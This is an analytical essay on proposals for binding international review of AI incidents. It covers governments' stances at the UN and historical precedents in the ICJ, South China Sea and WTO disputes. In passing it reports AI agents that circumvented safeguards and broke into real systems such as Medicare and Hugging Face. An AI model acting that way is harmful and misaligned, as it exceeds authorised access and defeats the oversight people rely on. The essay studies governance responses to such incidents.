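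He also argued that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". The leaders' statement gives this fear some support, because the same short document covers both sharing incident reports and an institution that would convene states over a model's capabilities. A government that accepted the reports might find it harder to refuse the institution later, particularly once there were staff and a budget.

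Kratsios doubted that international bodies had the necessary expertise. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, and he urged the UN to share best practices so that countries could build their own capacity, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that he also listed work already under way in the United States: testing new models with the leading developers, clearinghouses for fixing software vulnerabilities, and guidance on how existing criminal law applies to harmful uses.

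Trump's own argument was about the American lead in AI. He told the General Assembly that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle a technology he said would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution (The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). The events of the summer fit his concern about the lead. As far as is publicly known, a review body working in those months would have examined only American companies. Any leaked secrets would have been American, and Chinese developers would have learned from the findings without being examined themselves.

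The accountability argument is weaker against a treaty than against a regulator imposed from outside. The Senate must approve a treaty before the United States can ratify it, so American representatives could decide whether to accept review and on what terms. The administration also was not asking Congress for much. Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific regulation, and most of the measures Kratsios listed come from the executive branch.

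National rules also do little for a country in Australia's position, because most of the evidence is overseas. When Kratsios advised legislating at home, he did not offer American help in obtaining that evidence. The United States might reply that two governments can arrange such help between themselves. It was already discussing with China a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The administration therefore accepts some exchange of information, even with its main rival, as long as no third party examines the evidence.

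The concern about the lead applies more strongly to capability thresholds than to investigations of past incidents. Thresholds could delay a new model, which is what Trump objects to. An investigation need not delay anything, though it could still expose secrets. In their reported remarks, neither Trump nor Kratsios addressed incident review separately, so it is hard to know whether they would refuse a body that investigated incidents and had no say over development.

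### China's position

China supports a larger UN role in AI and did so well before September. In May its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said China backed a central role for the organisation (Xinhua's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*). He has also used a Council debate on settling disputes amid rapid technological change to ask countries to support the UN as the main channel for governing technology (El Balad's *الصين*). At the September meeting he called for better regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He also told technology giants to "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public" (dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*).

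Much of Fu's speech criticized American power, although he did not name the United States. He objected to major powers that keep their technological edge through monopoly, and to exclusive "small circles" that force countries to choose a side. He said these practices lead to incompatible technical standards and harm smaller countries' development (etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026)). 24 Chasa's *Китай призова за развитие на изкуствения интелект в полза на човечеството* reported that he also defended every state's right to choose its own AI products and called for more open-source technology.

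The complaint has substance. In June the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline to comply. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had relied on a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools were more restricted. A small country that cannot build its own systems may see losing access as a more immediate risk than an escaped agent.

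Fu and his colleagues have said much less about outside scrutiny of Chinese firms. In their reported statements from 2026, they do not offer to let foreign reviewers examine a Chinese developer's logs, models or staff. "Regulation by law" most naturally means Chinese law, which already covers algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content. In July, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, used "digital sovereignty" to mean a country's right to choose its AI products freely (Zhang (2026), in *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides*). China could use the same phrase to justify keeping inspectors out, but this is untested because there has been no actual proposal for it to accept or reject.

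The organisers of the September meeting invited two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, to make statements. But *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) lists four guest speakers, none of them from a Chinese company. The Council therefore heard what American developers would accept, but nothing comparable from their Chinese competitors.

In July, China also launched its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai, with 29 founding members including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as an intergovernmental body outside the UN system. That fits poorly with Fu's wish for the UN to be the main channel, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. At least one government, Kazakhstan's, backed both efforts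 by joining the Chinese organisation and signing the leaders' statement.

Open-source models, which China promotes, would complicate any review. A company holds the logs for a model it runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, the logs belong to whoever runs the model, who may be impossible to find. American negotiators would probably notice that a treaty placing duties only on developers would produce more evidence about closed American systems than about open Chinese ones.

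### Britain, France and Russia

Britain wants stronger oversight of companies but has been cautious about new institutions. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that public protection could not be left to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). He also wanted governments to ensure that AI companies were transparent and to guard better against accidents. Britain already tests advanced models through AISI by agreement with developers. A new UN inspectorate might put those agreements at risk, which is one possible reason Britain did not sign.

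France went further and asked for an institution. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged countries to write rules together within the UN and to set up a global governance mechanism. In late September President Emmanuel Macron called for an international organisation to stop a few companies or states from controlling the most powerful models, according to Таралеж's *Макрон призова за международен контрол върху изкуствения интелект*. That aim overlaps with both China's complaint and the Nordic statement. In June he had asked more narrowly for wealthy democracies to cooperate on regulation, and had called the American restriction on Anthropic's models "strictly nationalist" (AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026)).

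France obtained a voluntary text, the Paris Call for AI Safety, from an online meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers that Macron held on 9 November. According to Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the terms, participants backed independent evaluation of advanced models, common criteria for reporting security incidents, and early warnings about cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers are to disclose known risks and build ways of shutting a model down. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

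France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended, but none of the three countries was among the signatories that the French presidency announced. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The American companies were willing to sign an international text that their own government had not signed, but the text did not oblige them to let anyone investigate an incident.

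Russia's position was close to the American one. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Under a consensus rule, any government could block a review, including a review of a company from its own country.

### What Altman and Amodei asked for

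The two chief executives asked for more international oversight than their government would accept. Altman told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. He wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, infrastructure operators and experts could share warnings. At the G7 summit in June, he had proposed an international forum that would also provide impartial analysis of what models can do.

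Amodei asked the Council for narrow agreements that every country could support, starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, better evaluation and verification systems, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. Eleven days earlier he had published an essay asking AI companies to slow down and calling for independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier developers.

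These requests cover the duty to report fairly well, but not the other parts of binding review. Neither man is reported to have proposed letting an international body demand a company's logs after an incident, publish findings over the company's objections, or require it to change a model. Amodei's essay comes closest, since complete access would presumably include the records an investigator needs. Much would depend on who chose the evaluators, whether a company could later dismiss them, and whether they could report to a foreign government.

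Under Altman's proposal, OpenAI would have reported the Medicare intrusion sooner and in a standard form. Australia would still have had only the company's word on whether the agent had taken credentials, and OpenAI's account of that changed. A company that grades its own incidents can also keep an embarrassing one below the level at which other countries are told. It may do so without any dishonesty, because staff who know that a model was not pursuing a harmful goal might be inclined to grade the incident leniently.

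The companies may have been sincere despite the gap. Executives with a few minutes before the Council would not normally set out an inspection procedure, and asking for even this much was risky. Roytburg reported that after Amodei's essay, Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei by name. The Pentagon had earlier designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Companies in that position might reasonably ask for less than they would accept.

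A company could invite foreign investigators in without a treaty, but the June order shows how its home state might stop it. An investigator from an affected state may need to run the model again to find out why it acted as it did, and a rule barring foreign nationals from using the model could make that illegal. The investigator would then need Washington's consent as well as the company's.

### The UN process and the scientists' letter

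The UN's existing AI bodies can study and discuss incidents but cannot investigate them. Guterres set up a 39-member advisory group in 2023, and the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel in 2025. In July 2026 the UN convened all 193 members in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew on the panel's first report (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

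On the day of the leaders' statement, the panel released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risks from loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The brief included an account of the Hugging Face incident. Guterres endorsed the leaders' proposal and encouraged outside experts, including those at AI companies, to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)). Such cooperation is voluntary, so a company could decline to explain an incident, and the panel would then have to work from what was already public.

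On 13 October about 400 scientists proposed in an open letter that an international body set standards for containing AI systems and keep a registry of incidents. Containment was a sensible place to start after that summer's intrusions. A registry could show that the same failure had occurred at two companies, but it would depend on what companies chose or were required to submit. To conduct binding review, the body would also need the power to investigate.

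The next UN meeting in this process is due on 15 December. Given the American position, a mandate to negotiate an institution with powers over companies is unlikely for now. The signatories could start with a smaller group of willing states, as France did in November, but the group's only authority over developers based elsewhere would come from controlling access to its members' markets.

### Whether a crisis would change the answer

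In March 2026 Chatham House, a London policy institute, published an argument that only a crisis makes international bodies of this kind possible. The incidents that followed partly tested it. They clearly influenced the leaders, whose statement refers to AI systems that had circumvented safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They were also part of the background to the Council meeting. It is harder to attribute the rise in attention to AI to them. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's General Debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, but the technology had spread so far by then that many leaders would probably have mentioned it anyway.

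By early December the response consisted of statements, plans for national laws and voluntary commitments, including an accord that companies signed at the White House six days after the Council met. No state had agreed to let an international body investigate its developers. Supporters of the crisis argument could answer that the summer's incidents did too little damage to count as a crisis. They may be right, but they would then need to specify how much harm would be enough. Otherwise the argument is consistent with any outcome, because every failure to create a body could be explained by saying that the last incident was too small.

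The UN created its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue before any of these incidents, which suggests that governments will set up advisory bodies in calm periods. The argument is more plausible if limited to bodies with power over states and companies.

A crisis could lead governments away from international review. In June the United States responded to a security concern about Anthropic's models by closing them to foreigners. After a disaster involving an American model, Washington might classify the logs on security grounds, and Beijing could well do the same with a Chinese model. Governments do not necessarily change their minds when they are victims themselves either. OpenAI's agents had also got into American government sites, and nothing in Trump's or Kratsios's reported remarks suggests that this softened the refusal.

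If a serious incident did bring the home states to negotiate, the developer's routine deletion of logs could destroy the evidence before the talks ended. Governments that expect a crisis to lead to negotiations have reason to draft rules on preserving logs and admitting investigators in advance, even if the United States will not sign them now.

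## Two great powers that rejected a court's ruling: Nicaragua v. United States and the South China Sea arbitration

The United States in the 1980s and China in the 2010s each lost an international case brought by a much smaller state. Both had consented in advance to some form of compulsory jurisdiction, but both refused to take part in the decisive stage or comply with the ruling. Both cases continued, but the judges had to establish the facts without one side's help.

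### How advance consent works

States can accept the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction by depositing a standing declaration with the UN secretary-general. Iceland did so in February 2026, bringing the total to 75 states (Karsu, 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*), or about 39% of the UN's members. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council among them. France withdrew in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The People's Republic of China dropped an earlier Chinese government's acceptance in 1972, and neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made a declaration.

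The total overstates how much states have agreed to, because they can attach conditions to their declarations. Greece, for example, excludes defensive military action. Since 2023, Canada has required a state to give at least six months' written notice before suing it. *Compulsory in Name Only* (Penny, 2026) calls this an effective withdrawal. According to *Necessitated Negotiations* (Marquardt, 2026), Germany narrowed its declaration in October 2025 in response to a case Nicaragua brought over Gaza. A notice period like Canada's would be especially damaging in an AI case, since a developer that keeps its logs for 30 days could have deleted them five months before the case began.

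Exit terms matter as much as the conditions. Colombia gave notice ending its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction on 5 December 2001, and Nicaragua sued it the next day. An AI treaty that allowed immediate exit would favour the firm's home state, which might hear of an incident from the firm before the affected state did. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare intrusion for 29 days before it told Australia, and a government that learned of it in that time could have left such a treaty before Australia had a case to bring. A treaty could prevent this by keeping every incident from before a state's exit open to review.

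### Nicaragua v. United States

The United States could end its 1946 declaration with six months' notice. By early 1984 it was funding and arming the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and its agents had mined Nicaraguan ports. On 6 April 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN that the declaration would no longer apply to disputes with Central American states or arising from events in the region. The change was to take effect at once and last two years. Nicaragua filed its case three days later.

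On 26 November 1984, after both sides had argued the point, the International Court of Justice found by 15 votes to 1 that it had jurisdiction over the case. According to the analysis issued with the judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984), the United States had freely promised other states six months' notice and could not disregard that promise. American lawyers had argued that Nicaragua's own declaration had no fixed term, so Nicaragua could have left at any time and had no right to insist on the delay. The judges answered that reciprocity applies to the substance of what states accept and does not excuse a state from its own terms for leaving.

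On 18 January 1985 the United States told the court it would take no further part in the case, calling the judgment "clearly and manifestly erroneous as to both fact and law". A December 1984 draft of its public explanation, held in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library file *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, describes the conflict as a political problem that no court could solve and collective self-defence as a sovereign right. It adds that the evidence against Nicaragua came from sensitive intelligence, which the United States would not present in public or to a court with two judges from Warsaw Pact countries. An American government asked to show a frontier model's logs to reviewers who included a Chinese national could raise nearly the same objection.

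In October 1985 the United States also gave notice that it would end its general acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, called this acceptance a failed experiment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects ‘Compulsory’ World Court Jurisdiction* (1985). In 1946 the United States had expected most countries to accept compulsory jurisdiction eventually, but by 1985 only about 26% of UN members had done so. Sofaer also accused Nicaragua of using the court for public relations. Roy Lee of the UN's legal office called the U.S. objection to political cases absurd, because almost every case before the court had been both legal and political. The United States remained willing to use the court by special agreement or where a treaty required it.

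The withdrawal took effect in April 1986 but did not affect Nicaragua's case. Under the court's rules, jurisdiction that exists when a case is filed continues even if a state later withdraws its consent.

### The 1986 judgment and the end of the claim

When a party does not appear, the statute of the International Court of Justice requires the judges to satisfy themselves that the claim is well founded in fact and law before ruling for the other side. In its 1986 merits judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the court explained that it could research the law on its own but could not fully make up for missing evidence. An absent state also loses the chance to challenge the other side's facts.

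The court had more evidence than might be expected with the United States absent. American officials had discussed the contra programme openly, and Congress had passed a law funding it. Five witnesses testified for Nicaragua, including David MacMichael, a former CIA officer. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, asked some of the questions an American lawyer would have asked, and MacMichael accepted that Nicaragua had supplied arms to rebels in El Salvador until early 1981. During the case, the State Department published its own account of Nicaraguan aggression, which the judges considered although nobody had formally submitted it. They were wary of such material because a state could gain an advantage by sending in documents without appearing in court to answer questions about them.

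On 27 June 1986 the court rejected the American claim of self-defence by 12 votes to 3. It found that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by training, arming and financing the contras, and had unlawfully used force by mining Nicaragua's ports. It ordered the United States to stop and pay compensation. The United States also won some points, despite its absence. The judges refused to treat the contras' atrocities as American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States directed them. They also applied a condition the United States had set in 1946, which excluded many disputes under multilateral treaties, but they reached much the same result through customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding.

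A state that wins a case can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, but in July and October 1986 the United States vetoed draft resolutions calling for compliance. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance, but could not enforce it. Russia also used its Security Council veto in 2015, to block a tribunal on the shooting down of flight MH17.

Nicaragua asked for at least $370.2 million in compensation, but the court never set an amount. Violeta Chamorro defeated the Sandinistas in the 1990 election. Her government, which wanted good relations with Washington and needed its aid, gave up the claim in September 1991, and the court closed the case.

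### The Philippines' case against China

China consented to arbitration when it ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The convention requires members to accept a binding procedure for many disputes about its meaning. Members can choose a court, but a dispute between members that have not chosen the same one goes to a panel of five arbitrators. Members can also exclude certain subjects, and in 2006 China excluded sea boundaries, historic title, military activities and some law enforcement.

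The Philippines started its case on 22 January 2013, after China had taken control of Scarborough Shoal, a fishing ground west of the main Philippine island. It asked whether China's "nine-dash line", drawn around most of the South China Sea, had any basis in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and what zones of water a state could claim around the reefs and rocks inside the line. It did not ask who owned the shoal or any other land, a question the convention does not cover.

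China refused to take part from the beginning. It named no representative, and in August 2013 it sent a note saying that it did not accept the arbitration, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's case page, *The South China Sea Arbitration*. The Permanent Court of Arbitration provided administrative staff, but five arbitrators made the decisions. China also declined to choose an arbitrator or help select the others. Under the convention's default rule, the president of another court, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, made the appointments. An absent state therefore could not disable the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States later did to the World Trade Organization's appeal court. China complained that the president was Japanese, but it had given up its own say in choosing the panel.

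In December 2014, eight days before its written defence was due, China published a position paper arguing that the arbitrators had no jurisdiction. It insisted that publishing the paper did not amount to taking part in the case. The arbitrators treated it as a formal objection anyway and held a separate hearing on jurisdiction in July 2015. In October they ruled that they had jurisdiction over seven of the Philippines' fifteen claims, and postponed the question for most of the others until they considered the facts.

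The arbitrators in the South China Sea case had to test the Philippine evidence with no opponent to challenge it. They put written questions to the Philippines and appointed their own experts on coral reefs, navigation and hydrography. They also obtained old surveys and records from British and French archives to find out what the reefs had looked like before China built on them. They sent everything to China for comment, but China did not respond on the substance.

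Chinese leaders had publicly described the construction on Mischief Reef as civilian, so the arbitrators declined to treat it as a military activity excluded from their jurisdiction. They did apply the military exclusion to a standoff between Chinese and Philippine vessels at Second Thomas Shoal, so China won that point even though it had not appeared in the case.

In a unanimous award on 12 July 2016, the arbitrators found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to resources beyond what the convention allowed, according to the summary in the Peace Palace Library's *The South China Sea Arbitration (12 July 2016) PCA Case No. 2013-19*. They found that no feature in the Spratly Islands could generate a 200-nautical-mile economic zone, so Mischief Reef and Second Thomas Shoal lay in the Philippine zone. They also found that China had damaged coral reefs and unlawfully kept Filipino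 fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal.

China still rejects the 2016 South China Sea award, which its embassy in Manila called "illegal, null and void" in July 2026 (Associated Press, *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing*, 2026). A Philippine sailor lost a thumb in a clash at Second Thomas Shoal in June 2024, and Chinese coast guards attacked Philippine sailors there with wooden sticks on 20 July 2026 (ANI, *On tenth anniversary, China sprays invective over South China Sea ruling*, 2026).

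### How good the legal objections were

The United States had a reasonable argument that Nicaragua had never properly accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 1929 Nicaragua signed a declaration accepting the jurisdiction of the court's predecessor, but it also had to ratify the agreement that set up that court. It sent a telegram in 1939 saying the ratification was on its way, but there is no record that the document arrived. If Nicaragua was never bound, the United States could not have sued it, so the complaint about fairness is understandable. Eleven of the sixteen judges nonetheless held that Nicaragua was bound, relying on the declaration's "potential effect" and on nearly 40 years of official publications that had listed it as bound.

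But the American case was weaker than that vote suggests. A 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce also provided for disputes to go to the court. This second basis for jurisdiction covered a narrower set of claims, but only two judges rejected it. The judges, including the American judge, Schwebel, unanimously rejected the argument that a court should not hear a case about an ongoing armed conflict.

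China's best objection was that the case concerned sea boundaries, which it had excluded from compulsory arbitration more than six years before the Philippines sued. This was a stronger position than that of the United States, which made its exclusion only three days before Nicaragua sued. The arbitrators answered that a boundary is needed only where two states' zones overlap. They found that no Spratly feature was large or habitable enough to generate an economic zone, so there was no overlap around Mischief Reef. Part of their jurisdiction therefore depended on a disputed factual finding. The largest feature, Itu Aba, has fresh water and a Taiwanese garrison, and critics consider the arbitrators' test for a habitable island stricter than the one many states apply to their own islands.

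China also argued that it and the Philippines had agreed to negotiate. It relied mainly on a 2002 declaration with Southeast Asian states, which the arbitrators interpreted as a political commitment that did not rule out arbitration.

Both states had agreed that the judges would settle disputes about jurisdiction, so neither could end a case just by denying jurisdiction. The United States has since looked for a way around this. In 2007, a Senate committee recommended that it join the law of the sea convention only on the understanding that each state alone decides which of its activities are military (Damrosch, 2012, *The Impact of the Nicaragua Case on the Court and Its Role*). If an AI treaty had such a clause, a home state could end any review by calling the model military.

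### Leaving, staying away and denying validity

| Move | United States | China | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving before judgment | Left in January 1985, after losing on jurisdiction | Never joined the case | The case continued |
| Staying away | Missed the stage on the facts | Missed every stage | The judges had to test the evidence alone |
| Denying validity | Rejected the rulings of 1984 and 1986 | Rejected the awards of 2015 and 2016 | None, but the state did not comply |

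The United States' withdrawal partway through its case was harder to defend than China's refusal to appear at all. The International Court of Justice pointed out that a state that argues about jurisdiction accepts that it may lose the argument. China avoided that inconsistency, but it had no lawyers at the hearings to question the Philippines' experts.

If a developer or government refused to take part in an AI review, the review would suffer more than these two cases did. Congress had published its funding for the contras, and satellites could photograph Mischief Reef, but the developer usually holds the records that explain why an AI agent broke into a server. An AI treaty would therefore need a rule for missing evidence, such as one that lets reviewers presume that logs a firm destroyed or a government withheld would have counted against that party.

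A state can deny a ruling's validity and stay in the treaty. China is still a party to the law of the sea convention and keeps its benefits. The United States ended its general consent to the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, which also protected it from later cases. Similarly, in 2005 it left an agreement that had let Germany and Mexico sue it over the consular rights of prisoners on death row.

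### What the rulings achieved without compliance

There is little sign that the 1986 judgment changed American policy. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the contras two days before the ruling, and the aid still went ahead. Congress ended military aid in 1988, but the Iran-Contra scandal and a regional peace plan were more obvious reasons than the judgment.

The clearest case of partial compliance by China is at Scarborough Shoal. Filipino fishermen returned there in October 2016, as the award required, after President Rodrigo Duterte visited Beijing and played down the ruling. China presented their return as a result of better relations, and its coast guard later blocked the fishermen again. More recent cases of Chinese restraint may not be due to the award. *Against the odds* (Robles, 2026) reports that officials and analysts credit Manila's deterrence strategies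 with making China "at least hesitate".

Damage to reputation is harder to measure. SunStar's *14 nations mark 10 years of SCS ruling, reject China's sweeping claims* (2026) lists fourteen states that called the award final and binding on its tenth anniversary, and the EU issued its own statement. Most of the fourteen are American allies. Vietnam and Malaysia, which also dispute China's claims, did not sign. China's defence ministry, army and ambassador all attacked the award that month, which suggests it still bothers them, though denunciations take little effort.

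The United States was among the fourteen, although it has never joined the convention and rejected the 1986 ruling against it. It has still used the award against China, so any damage to its reputation from the Nicaragua case was evidently limited. The damage to the court was also limited. Damrosch found that Washington had overstated the harm it predicted, and that the worst effect was on America's own willingness to take part in international dispute settlement.

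The rulings were also useful to other states. Indonesia cited the 2016 award in a 2020 note to the UN rejecting China's claims near its own waters. *PH reaffirms legal permanence of 2016 Arbitral Award* (Geducos, 2026) reports that the Philippine foreign secretary said courts elsewhere now cite the award, though she has an obvious interest in its standing. Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., could take up the award again because it was already final. Nicaragua, by contrast, had no fixed sum of compensation to return to after it gave up its claim.

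A finding about an AI firm could have more practical effect than either ruling, even if the firm's home state rejected it. Regulators in other countries could restrict the firm's model, and customers could stop buying it. They would not need the home state's permission, but the finding would need enough evidence to convince them.

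## How the United States stopped the WTO's appeal court

The United States stopped the appeal court of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for 166 members, by refusing to approve new judges. The court, called the Appellate Body, has had too few judges to hear new appeals since December 2019. The United States stayed in the WTO, whereas after the Nicaragua case it withdrew from a court's jurisdiction.

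### A system that losing states could not block

Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a state that lost a case could stop the other members from adopting the ruling. The WTO's founders removed that veto in 1995. A member with a complaint must first hold talks with the other side. If the talks fail, it can ask for a panel, a small group of trade specialists who judge that one case. The accused state can block the first request but not the second. Either side can then appeal on points of law to the seven-seat Appellate Body, where three members hear each case, according to *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, from Japan's trade ministry (METI).

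A ruling takes effect when the Dispute Settlement Body, a committee of all WTO members, adopts it. The committee adopts a ruling unless every member objects, and the winner has no reason to object. If the loser fails to comply, the committee can authorise the winner to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs on the loser's goods.

Few international courts have had as much authority as the WTO's appeal court. States accept the dispute system by joining the WTO, whereas the International Court of Justice often relies on optional declarations, and a winning state does not need the Security Council to enforce a ruling. Jennifer Hillman, a former Appellate Body member, told the Senate Finance Committee in 2020 that people had perceived the system as very strong. Members have started 644 disputes since 1995, according to the *Global Trade Update (March 2026)* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development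 agency.

The United States helped to design all this. It expected enforceable rules to make trade more predictable and to prevent rounds of tit-for-tat tariffs, and its exporters stood to gain from rulings that other governments could not block. Compliance was never perfect, though. In April 2026 the United States was still filing status reports on a 2001 ruling about Japanese steel and promising to consult Congress, as USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) records. (USTR is the Office of the United States Trade Representative.)

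### How one member emptied the court

The founders left one veto in place, over appointments to the Appellate Body. Members appoint its judges by consensus, so a single member's objection can block an appointment.

| Decision | Rule | Can one state block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | Goes ahead at the second request unless every member objects | Only the first time |
| Adopting a ruling | Goes ahead unless every member objects or a party has appealed | Not while the appeal court works |
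| Authorising retaliation | Goes ahead unless every member objects | No |
| Appointing an appeal judge | Needs a decision to which no member objects | Yes |

In 2011 the Obama administration declined to support a second term for Hillman, an American, and in 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang of South Korea because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the first Trump administration refused to let members fill any vacancy. Two terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving one judge (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, 2020). The last judge's term ended in late 2020.

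President Joe Biden's administration kept the block. It wanted members to reconsider appeals as part of wider reform talks, according to Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. Trump's second administration has also kept the block. On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the seats, and the United States again refused (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026).

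An empty appeal court also undermines the panels below it, because members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A state that loses can delay adoption indefinitely by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. By blocking appointments, the United States therefore gave losing states back the veto over rulings that the WTO's founders had removed.

The WTO's general rules allow votes when consensus fails, but its dispute rules require consensus for appointments to the appeal court, and the other members have not tried to force a vote. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), a history of the reform talks, finds that members disagree about most things but broadly want to keep making decisions by consensus. Many probably expect to need a veto themselves one day.

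### The American complaints and the replies

The main US complaint is that the judges made law. USTR's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) accuses them of repeatedly failing to apply the agreements as written, and in 2026 American diplomats said they had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. They describe the limits on the court as "vital to U.S. sovereignty", because without them the country could become subject to rules that Congress never approved. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting* (2025) also objects that the system in effect treats earlier interpretations as binding, so a mistake in one case carries over into the next. The United States also complained that the court missed its 90-day deadline for deciding appeals and let judges finish cases after their terms had ended.

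Many of the rulings that angered Washington were about trade remedies, the extra duties a country may put on imports that it considers subsidised or unfairly cheap. In *이러려고 7년을 막았나…美 반대로 전원공석인 WTO 상소기구, 슈퍼301조 발동시 제동장치 없어*, the Korean journalist 도 presents these limits on American protection as the real motive for the block. The best-known fight was over "zeroing". Suppose a foreign firm makes one sale at $10 below the fair price and another at $10 above it. Its average price is fair, but American officials counted the second sale as zero and found $10 of unfair pricing. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against versions of this method. The United States had a respectable legal answer, since the agreement on duties against unfair pricing requires panels to accept a government's reading wherever the text permits more than one.

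Defenders of the court, as summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*, point to vague treaty language and a lack of resources. Judges have to give a vague clause some meaning to decide a case. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) was harsher. It called the accusation of chronic rule-breaking false and made the same accusation against USTR, noting that the United States had lost far more cases than any other country. That count does little to settle the dispute, because a country could lose many cases either by often breaking the rules or by facing a biased court.

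The United States was right that the court missed its deadlines, but leaving seats empty could only make the delays worse. Its complaint that the judges overreached is harder to dismiss. A three-quarters majority of members can adopt an official interpretation of a WTO agreement, but members have never done so. A government that thought the judges had misread a treaty therefore had no practical way to correct them, and could only comply, accept retaliation or attack the court.

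### Appeals into the void

According to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026), losing states had by July 2026 appealed more than thirty panel rulings to a court that could not hear them. Developing countries, including China, India and Indonesia, filed more than half of these appeals. So most of the benefits of the American veto went to other governments, and some of them, like Washington, used the court's paralysis to block rulings they disliked.

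The United States made the oddest of these appeals. In January 2026 a panel upheld a Chinese complaint about American tax credits that gave clean energy projects a bonus for using American steel and components. The United States had not disputed that the credits broke the rules, arguing only that they protected public morals. It gave notice of its appeal on 23 February, and the next day it blocked appointments to the appeal court for the 95th time (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

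Part of the system still works. In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new disputes, adopted five panel rulings without an appeal and settled eight other cases between themselves (EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the text of a WTO release). The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, has called it a "myth" that the system is not functioning, while conceding that appeals go "into the void" (The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026)). But members use it less. UNCTAD found that new disputes fell from an average of 19 a year in 2010–2019 to 8.5 in 2020–2025. The pandemic may explain some of the drop, and new cases rose slightly from 10 in 2024 to 13 in 2025 (MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026)).

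Brazil is now testing what remains of the WTO's dispute system. In November 2026 it asked for a panel to rule on additional American duties of 25% and 12.5%. The United States used the one objection it is allowed, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again. If Brazil wins, however, the United States can appeal to a court that no longer functions.

Even if the court were restored, smaller countries would have a weak remedy. Naidu points out that a state with a small market cannot do enough damage by retaliating to make a large state comply.

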